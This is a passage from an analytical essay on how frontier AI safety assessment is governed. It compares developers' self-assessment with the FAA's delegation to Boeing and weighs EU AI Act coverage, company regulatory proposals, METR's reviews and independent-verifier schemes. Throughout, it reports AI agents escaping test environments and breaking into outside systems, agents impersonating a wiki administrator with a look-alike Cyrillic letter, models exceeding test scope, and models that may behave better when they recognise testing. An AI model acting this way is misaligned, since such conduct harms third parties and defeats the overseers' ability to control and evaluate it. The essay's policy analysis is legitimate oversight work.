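| Who judges the results | Developer, but the Commission can overrule it | Developer | Developer | Institute gives its view, developer decides |
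| Who may check | AI Office | Attorney general; the emergency office receives reports | State oversight office and attorney general | The institute, as far as the developer allows |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of yearly sales, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

### Whether EU law covers testing before release

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents to the AI Office, but it considered them insufficient and sent the companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*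 (2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also relays the reported argument that the break-outs could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

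The companies' best defence is that the Act may not apply to research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point. Zhang adds that the Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. On this reading, a company that is only testing a model has no duties under the Act for that model yet.

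The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition is a poor fit for a model that escapes by accident and attacks real companies.

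The Commission's interpretation is more sensible for a model that a company later sells. The developer has to assess such a model before release, and it would be strange if the law required the test but didn't cover the dangers of the test itself. A defender of the exemption could reply that the Act regulates products, so it can require good test results on the day of release without regulating the laboratory. Ordinary law, including the law against hacking, would still apply in the laboratory.

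A model that the company never sells is a harder case, because lawyers have to decide whether using it internally can count as putting it on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that building a model into the company's own system can count if the company puts that system into service. It makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. However, the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU, and much of American companies' internal use happens elsewhere.

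Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines four ways the Act might cover models that developers use only internally, and the exemptions that might defeat each one. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that companies can't assume such models fall outside the Act. The question matters for the Hugging Face case because, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

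The same uncertainty affects incident reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. Soares says OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. A regulator that learns about accidents from developers needs a rule that makes clear when they must report.

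Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest powers are poorly suited to the problem. It can order a company to take a model off the market, but that has no effect if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. He suggested that regulators make clear which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Unlike a recall, such safeguards would address the next test.

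### Who should decide what is safe enough

OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation in June 2026. It would make CAISI's evaluations of the most capable models mandatory before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The plan also includes yearly outside audits, and it would override state laws on the same risks.

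Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, accepts that publishing the findings might be enough for most risks. It isn't enough for the worst ones, since neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Khan is also right that the deadline lets more models through unchecked when the evaluator is busier. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and CAISI has two teams that need six weeks per model. The teams can evaluate about 17 of the 20, and the other three would be released unexamined. A developer worried about the findings would also have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of giving automatic permission.

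Khan's other main objection is to the timing. Congress could override state laws in a day, but there is no agreed way yet to measure some of the risks OpenAI's plan covers, such as losing control of a model or AI that speeds up its own development. If Congress acted before CAISI had working tests, the state laws would be gone with nothing effective in their place. The plan would also have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, and Khan warns that whoever designs the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous, regardless of the statute's wording.

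Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stronger regulator. According to Khan, its plan resembles the FAA's system and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That power would only be as good as the standard used to decide whether a model passes.

ARI concentrates on that standard. It points out that existing state laws make developers publish frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. Under its plan, the federal government would set minimum standards for every framework, and then ask two separate questions:

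- **Is the developer following its framework?** Government examiners would check this at first, and accredited private verifiers might later help.
- **Is the framework good enough?** Only the government would ever answer this.

The plan would cover models used internally as well as those released to the public. It would also let officials halt a dangerous activity for 72 hours, after which they would need to ask a court for more time. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule was at least as protective.

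ARI separates the two questions correctly. Whether a developer ran the tests it promised can mostly be checked from records. How much risk the public should bear isn't a technical question, so a company's expertise gives it no special right to answer it. But Khan's objection about measurement applies here too, because the government can't write a meaningful minimum standard for loss of control until someone has a reliable test for it. Downer's point about aircraft engines also applies, since officials would depend on the developers' knowledge to judge whether a proposed test made sense.

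ARI expects the government to learn partly from what developers already do, and to raise the minimum requirements as developers show that stronger measures are feasible. It would not allow the public's safety margin to fall from one review to the next. A developer might therefore keep quiet about a costly safeguard so that it doesn't become compulsory. But a developer that already uses the safeguard might welcome a rule that makes its competitors pay for it too.

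### How this differs from Boeing's arrangement with the FAA

Members of a frontier developer's safety team, like those of Boeing's ODA unit, assess a product that their employer wants to sell, and the government depends heavily on what they report. But the FAA delegated its authority to Boeing's unit members and remained responsible for their findings.

Regulators never delegated most of the self-assessment that AI developers do, because no regulator had been responsible for it before. Companies were already testing their models before new laws attached duties to that work. The European Commission comes closest to the FAA's position, because it can evaluate a model and order its withdrawal. Even under EU law, though, the developer carries out its legal duties in its own name, and its decision that a model is safe doesn't become the Commission's.

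This has one advantage over ODA. A developer can't present its own verdict as the government's, so the public has less reason to mistake self-assessment for official approval. The FAA also gradually handed over work it had once done or closely supervised, whereas governments are starting to check work they had left entirely to AI companies.

If a government stopped trusting an AI developer, it would find it harder than the FAA did to take over the safety checks. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA could send its own inspectors to examine finished aircraft against an existing design and set of rules. A government could order an AI developer to stop, if the law allowed that, but to take over the developer's assessments it would first need the staff to run them and a standard for deciding which models should pass.

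## Whether frontier AI companies meet the conditions

No government is ready to take over the safety assessments that AI developers now do themselves, so a lot depends on how well the developers do them. Research on aviation suggests asking whether the companies share a regulator's goals and whether their record justifies trusting them. Someone outside the companies also has to be able to check the work.

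### Why the companies might share the public's goal

A business that lets an AI agent handle its code or its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions, so developers earn money by making models reliable. A disaster at one company could also lead governments to restrict all AI developers, much as American utilities feared that one more nuclear accident would end nuclear power.

Developers have some reason to fear lawsuits too. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable rather than what is common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by operating it without a working radio receiver, even though many tugs had none, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer that skips a cheap precaution therefore can't defend itself just by showing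 that its competitors skip it too.

The people running these companies also say they are afraid of what they are building, and they and their families would be among the victims if humans lost control of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to slow development soon.

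Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed cautious steps that he says cost the company business, including strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these steps were expensive, although he thinks other considerations compelled the company to take several of them. Expensive steps are better evidence of concern for safety than speeches, because a company without that concern would have avoided them. These steps show that Anthropic gives safety some weight, but they don't show how much.

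### Why they might not

Competition is the main reason to doubt that frontier AI companies meet the conditions. Suppose that testing a model for another month would lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The extra month is worth $10 billion to society. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than it owns, so in purely financial terms the month is worth at most $1 billion to its shareholders. If competitors would take $3 billion of its business in the meantime, it releases the model.

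If every developer has to wait, most of the lost business comes back, and the delay might cost each of them only $500 million. They would all be better off under a rule that binds everyone, so a chief executive can sincerely call for a slowdown while running the company as fast as possible.

If so, the rules a company asks for should reveal more about its goals than its behavior without them does. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It supported California's SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But it also shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, argued that the bill set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's AI systems. Mowshowitz thought the draft wasn't clearly better than no law. Amodei agreed that the company could have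 handled the matter better.

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top": raising standards across the industry by showing that a leading company can be responsible. He argues that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He may be right, since few competitors would copy the safety practices of a company with weak models. But anyone who believes this will see falling behind as a safety problem in itself, and will find it hard to justify any precaution that takes a long time. The company's investors also want it to stay at the frontier, which gives outsiders a reason to be careful with the argument. Those investors will soon include the public, as Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, observed that the company's message to investors differs from its other rhetoric.

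The potential harm is also much larger than in aviation. Boeing could pay for two crashes, but Kierans and colleagues warn that the damage from advanced AI might exceed what any industry could pay. Fear of lawsuits would then have little effect on how much a developer spends to prevent the worst outcomes, because it would bear only a small share of the harm. Most victims also wouldn't be customers, so they couldn't punish a careless developer by switching to a competitor.

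It may also be hard to establish who caused the harm. After a crash, investigators usually have the wreckage and know who built the aircraft. With AI, somebody might steal a model, or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and cause damage months later. Even when the developer is responsible, most of the evidence may be in its own files. Anthropic, for example, searched transcripts that outsiders couldn't see and found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

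Finally, a developer may care about safety as much as a regulator does but think the danger is smaller. In the cost model used earlier to measure goal congruence, a firm that underestimates the expected harm by a factor of ten spends the same on precaution as one that has to bear only a tenth of it. The two effects multiply, so a company that would bear a fifth of the harm and believes the danger is a fifth of its real size leaves 25 times as much expected harm as would be best for society. Optimism may be common at these companies, because people who think the danger is very large are less likely to work there.

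Developers probably want nearly as much everyday reliability as a regulator would, since customers quickly notice unreliable models. Their goals differ most from the public's on rare, enormous disasters, which are the main reason to regulate developers.

### Whether the companies have kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored them on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Most of the companies scored zero on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret, so some may have done more than the scores suggest. Still, a regulator would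 have had little evidence for deciding which companies to trust.

Promises a company makes to itself are even easier to change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. According to Calvin, the policy's third version dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

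Some flexibility is sensible, because nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company will most want to rewrite it. A regulator can rely on the promise only if someone outside the company has to approve changes to it.

### What the companies disclosed

The companies have volunteered a good deal of damaging information. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the simulation was misconfigured.

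Anthropic found a fourth incident in August because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Companies increasingly assess their models with AI tools, which can make mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts relied on an AI agent and missed the set containing this incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

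Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In a letter to Congress, the company called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Its later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security, but also to two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The first explanation resembles Southwest Airlines' claim that individual human error had caused its missed inspections, but Anthropic corrected its account in public.

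OpenAI's record on disclosure looks worse in at least one case. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They also impersonated an administrator by replacing one letter of their username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it.

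Disclosing lapses can improve a company's reputation for honesty while damaging its reputation for competence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, covers several lapses in training and monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. A regulator should give the company credit for admitting this, but also ask why it happened and check later whether it has happened again.

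### Slowdowns and resignations

Cotra notes that after the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

A company in a race gives up a lot by slowing down, so this counts in both companies' favour. Boeing's managers, with their countdown clock, seemed unwilling to take this kind of step. But each company chose to slow down and can speed up again when it likes, whereas the FAA decided when the grounded 737 MAX could return to service.

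Some employees have left because they no longer trusted their company. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the same spring, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI stopped threatening to take shares from departing employees who refused to sign after a journalist revealed the practice.

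A few resignations can't show what most employees think, since satisfied employees rarely announce it. The resignations matter more as a warning that those who remain may be less willing to raise doubts, since the people who are willing often leave. A regulator needs such people on staff if it has to judge developers by who works there, as Downer thinks the FAA did with aircraft engineers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

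The best outside evidence on whether a developer's safety assessment deserves trust comes from METR. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's argument has several layers:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they have hidden from testers.
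- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage in most of the cases considered.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that the public version leaves out. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and they made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but didn't change any of their conclusions.

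Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it trained them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing the examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

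Such methods might miss a problem partly because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this concern in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. METR's main disagreement was about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that the tests never give a false alarm. If the tests would expose 95 percent of seriously misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent. If they would expose only half, a clean result lowers it only to about 5 percent. A company can therefore report a clean result truthfully without having learned much about whether its model is misaligned.

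METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting its evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and it counted missing answers as "no" when summarizing the results. METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but METR's own tests and other evidence available by then supported the conclusion.

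METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the risk had been low in July, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, so the company both set the threshold and decided whether its models had crossed it.

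All this suggests that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe in mid-2026, but it gives a regulator much less reason to trust the company's next assessment. If the risk is low mainly because the models aren't capable enough, that conclusion will stop holding as they improve. METR's own evaluators report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities that models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

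Anthropic did invite this criticism and let METR publish it. Boeing's unit members had no comparable way to tell the public that the company's safety assessment was inadequate. A developer that commissions no such reviews could look safer only because nobody has examined it.

### What outside experts can see

The FAA's team overseeing Boeing's unit had only 45 people, but the FAA could demand documents, send inspectors into the factory and refuse to approve an aircraft. Banks face even closer supervision. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators about each bank every quarter. They found nothing similar for frontier AI. Developers are reluctant to share information about their models, and some may not even document their internal tests in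 detail.

Governments have some expertise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI itself reported that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI's staff probably understood what they were testing better than the two FAA employees who reviewed MCAS understood that system.

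But AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, so the model was able to act against outsiders during a government test. AISI has since changed that practice. Independent experts can also make mistakes, and testing AI models can itself be dangerous.

The bigger difference from the FAA is that AISI and METR see only what a company agrees to show them. In 2025 METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, along with other material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the October 2026 review, it had only the internal report. That month Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, as well as company hardware and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026)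 reported that Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described what was missing. The arrangement is a large improvement, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, and Anthropic could presumably offer the next evaluator less favourable terms.

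Cotra, who works at METR, thinks there is an earlier problem, which is that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for an inspector to confirm or disprove. Boeing had to show that a hazardous failure would happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours, so reviewers could find the doubtful assumption in its calculation. Nobody can do that with a claim that risk is "low". Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to focus on producing and publishing much more evidence about the risk before anyone tries to certify it as acceptable.

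### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Aviation regulators can check delegated work partly because engineers agree on what good work looks like. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. For the most critical software, engineers must link every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code, and they must trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no identifiable purpose counts as a fault even if it works.

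These rules don't work for a large AI model. Developers train the model on data, so an inspector can't match a requirement such as "do not attack other people's computers" to a line of code. The model may also give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that it will pass again. European aviation authorities have acknowledged the problem, and the industry body EUROCAE was aiming to finish the first aviation standard for governing AI in December 2026.

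Zietsman proposes applying aviation's rules to the documents that govern an AI system instead, such as the instructions a company gives it. These documents stay the same until someone edits them, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, include a way to test for it and state when they stop being valid. Zietsman has developed a framework for doing this, which would improve the documents but wouldn't show that the model obeys them. Obeying them wouldn't guarantee safety either, since the MCAS software worked as Boeing designed it and the design was dangerous.

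Another aviation rule could be more useful to AI regulators. A software tool that engineers use in certification loses its approval when the conditions around it change, unless the applicant can show that the change doesn't matter. Regulators could treat a developer's risk report the same way. Anthropic's August report would then stop counting as evidence once the company had a significantly more capable model, unless Anthropic could show that the report's argument still held.

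Aviation also has a long record of comparable accidents, and flights are similar enough for accidents per million flights to be a meaningful measure. Anthropic's broad search found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. In AISI's test, the model went beyond its instructions in 21 percent of runs. The rates differ so much mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no opportunity to attack anyone, while in AISI's test the model had both a reason to attack and an internet connection. Neither rate is an estimate of how often a model would do something similar at an ordinary company next year.

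When an aircraft crashes, investigators who work for neither the manufacturer nor the regulator establish why. AI has only the beginnings of such a system. METR published an investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in August 2026, and AISI investigated the incident in a test that it had set up itself. But no AI investigator has the independence and standing of a crash investigation agency.

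### What an approval system would need

Some people want governments to approve frontier models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Under this system, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, the regulator makes a company run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make it work for medicines and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

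| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that others can retrain or build into new systems |
| Companies the regulator can identify | One sponsor for each application | A few well-known developers, but many businesses that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | Harms that are hard to list, let alone give probabilities |
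| Tests the regulator can see | The regulator knows about trials before they begin | Mostly internal tests, with uneven records |
| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors, insurers and the police make it hard to sell unapproved drugs | Large data centres are noticeable, but smaller or foreign projects may not be |

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong and can measure how often it does. With AI, experts may be able to name a danger but not say how likely it is, and there may be other dangers no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They think the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. The other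 main obstacle is the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions.

An AI model can do harm before its developer applies for approval, because it can be stolen or escape from its test environment, whereas a drug that fails its trials is shelved and harms nobody. A regulator would therefore have to approve some stages of development as well as the finished model.

Requiring approval before release can bring a company's goals closer to the regulator's. A drug company earns most of its profits from new products, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers depend even more on their newest models and release them more often. If a regulator could delay a release, a reputation for honest testing would be worth a lot of money, and the competition to release models quickly, which now discourages caution, would give developers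 a reason to be careful. This would work only if the regulator could tell honest testing from testing that merely looked honest. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing some of its demands. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31 percent of their commitments to study them further.

### Young aviation had none of this either

Defenders of delegation in aviation could reply that this sets too high a standard. Early aircraft also changed quickly, accident data was scarce, and engineers wrote many of the standards only after people had died. Drug regulation started in much the same way. Carpenter and Ezell describe how a 1906 US law let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale but not block most of them beforehand. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof that they worked in 1962. If regulators had waited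 for good tests, they might never have learned how to design them.

This is a strong argument for starting to regulate AI with imperfect tools. The task is also easier in some ways than it was in early aviation, because a developer can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and record what it does, while investigators can't repeat a crash. Competition between countries doesn't have to weaken the rules either. Europe once regulated medicines more leniently than the United States, but it moved towards the American standard.

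But aviation and medicine could learn from their disasters because each one was limited. After the Comet crashes, for example, other companies built better aircraft. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape, leaving no opportunity to improve. Regulators in those fields also had decades to learn, while METR's reviews of models from July 2026 appeared in October and November, when the industry had already moved on.

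The history also supports delegation less than it supports regulation. The US government first delegated aviation safety work to fifty doctors it had picked itself, and they were doing a job the medical profession already understood.

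## Independent verifiers as an alternative to trusting the firm

Most current American proposals for checking frontier AI would rely on private experts, as the government did with its first medical examiners, but would let the developer choose them. The experts would work for an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to check a developer's safety practices. The hope is that a regulator could then oversee a developer even if the developer didn't share its goals or deserve its trust.

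Partial precedents include the airlines' trade association, which sends auditors to its members, and the EU's Code of Practice, which asks AI developers to use outside evaluators. A commentary in Fortune (2026) instead cites Boeing, which would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. That is formally true, but Boeing's own employees did most of the checking on the 737 MAX, so it matters a great deal whom the verifiers work for.

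### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the most developed version of the idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate. They think governments can't write technical rules for AI quickly enough. But if governments leave the rules to industry, companies end up deciding questions of values that voters should decide. International standards bodies don't solve this. Under one of their AI standards, a business sets its own objectives and then assesses itself against them.

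Under Hadfield and Clark's plan:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or as a principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. It requires every company in the industry to buy the services of one of them. The company can choose its regulator and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets the detailed requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
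5. The government audits the private regulators' results and can restrict, suspend or revoke their licences.

One of their examples is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer had to hire a licensed company to attack its models to find weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and make that standard more precise over time.

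Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because the licence guarantees quality. That is plausible for self-driving cars, since a government can count accidents, but much less plausible for biological weapons, where nobody may observe a failure until people have died. If officials can't tell good verification from bad, a private regulator can win customers by setting weaker requirements.

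The plan is also meant to reduce the government's work, because officials would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the plan would save little or no work there. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies are too few to support a competitive market of regulators, and they don't recommend their model for every case.

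### Whether an independent verifier would have caught MCAS

Hadfield and Clark treat the 737 MAX as a warning about their own proposal. They call the FAA's oversight "grossly underfunded and inadequate" and note that government inspectors had said so repeatedly before the crashes. They propose moving the checking from the manufacturer to independent companies, but they accept that the government would still have to pay for proper oversight of those companies. They also expect firms to keep looking for ways to evade the rules.

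One problem at Boeing was that the company set the pay of the unit members who checked its designs. Independent verifiers would have helped with this. An engineer at an outside firm could have reported the test pilot's slow reaction to MCAS without risking a career at Boeing, although the engineer's employer might have lost a contract.

Outside verifiers have less reason than employees to keep quiet about problems, but they also know about fewer of them. An outside engineer might never have heard about that simulator session, and a verifier who relied on Boeing's outdated safety documents would have missed the more powerful version of MCAS. Downer's argument about tacit knowledge applies to outside verifiers too.

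### Certification in return for legal protection

Hadfield and Clark would require companies to take part, whereas Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would attract them with legal protection. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that users caused by misusing its models.

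Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a criminal uses a phone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Without some protection from liability, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases goes to victims.

A developer loses this protection by behaving recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also doesn't apply to other laws, such as consumer protection law, or to harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from its secure environment and harms outsiders, so OpenAI could not have used the protection after its models attacked Hugging Face.

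For misuse by customers, though, the certificate would replace liability as the developer's main legal reason to be careful. A certified developer would bear almost none of the harm from misuse, so apart from protecting its reputation, it would have little reason to do more than the certificate required. Whether this is better or worse than liability depends on how demanding the verifier's standard is.

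Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for, so protecting developers from liability sacrifices the most in those cases. Ball offers a variant that would help, which limits full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, a court could presume the developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or the protection could disappear. A developer worth $1 trillion could then still have to pay for a $10 billion accident.

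Ball's main safeguard against lenient verifiers is a collective penalty. If the government revokes a verifier's licence for negligence, all of its clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. But officials will hesitate to punish several major companies for one verifier's mistake, and the companies will know it. Ball calls the measure a blunt instrument and expects the government to reserve it for serious misconduct. The scheme lacks the milder penalties that form the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid. Hadfield and Clark's option of restricting or suspending a licence would add some of them.

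### When developers choose and pay their judges

The obvious objection to both plans is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities shopped for the agency that would give the most generous rating, and the agencies competed by being lenient. Weil expects AI developers to shop for verifiers in the same way.

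Supporters reply that the government can take away a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that to do this, officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgements, and that verifiers were proposed because governments lack this expertise.

The number of clients matters here as well. Suppose a verifier earns the same profit from each of n developers and finds that one of them has an inadequate safety framework. If it says so, that developer moves to a competitor and the verifier loses 1/n of its profit. If it approves the framework, there is a chance q that the government finds out and revokes its licence, which costs it everything. Honesty is the more profitable choice only if

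q > 1/n.

A verifier with 20 clients will be honest if the chance of detection is above 5 percent. With two clients, the chance has to be above 50 percent. With one client, even certain detection would only make dishonesty as bad for the verifier as honesty.

If five verifiers compete for five frontier developers, each has one client on average, so the threat of losing its licence is almost no deterrent. If one verifier serves all five, the threat works when the chance of detection is above 20 percent, but there is no competition, and revoking the licence would leave every developer unchecked. Although this calculation leaves out reputation, lawsuits against the verifier and professional pride, all of which help, it suggests that the competition Hadfield, Clark and Ball want could make verifiers less honest in an industry this small.

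Staffing creates another conflict of interest. Ball expects some of the verifiers' experts to come from AI companies and to have a financial stake in them. Possible remedies include making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce the conflict but would also exclude some of the people best able to spot a problem.

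### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

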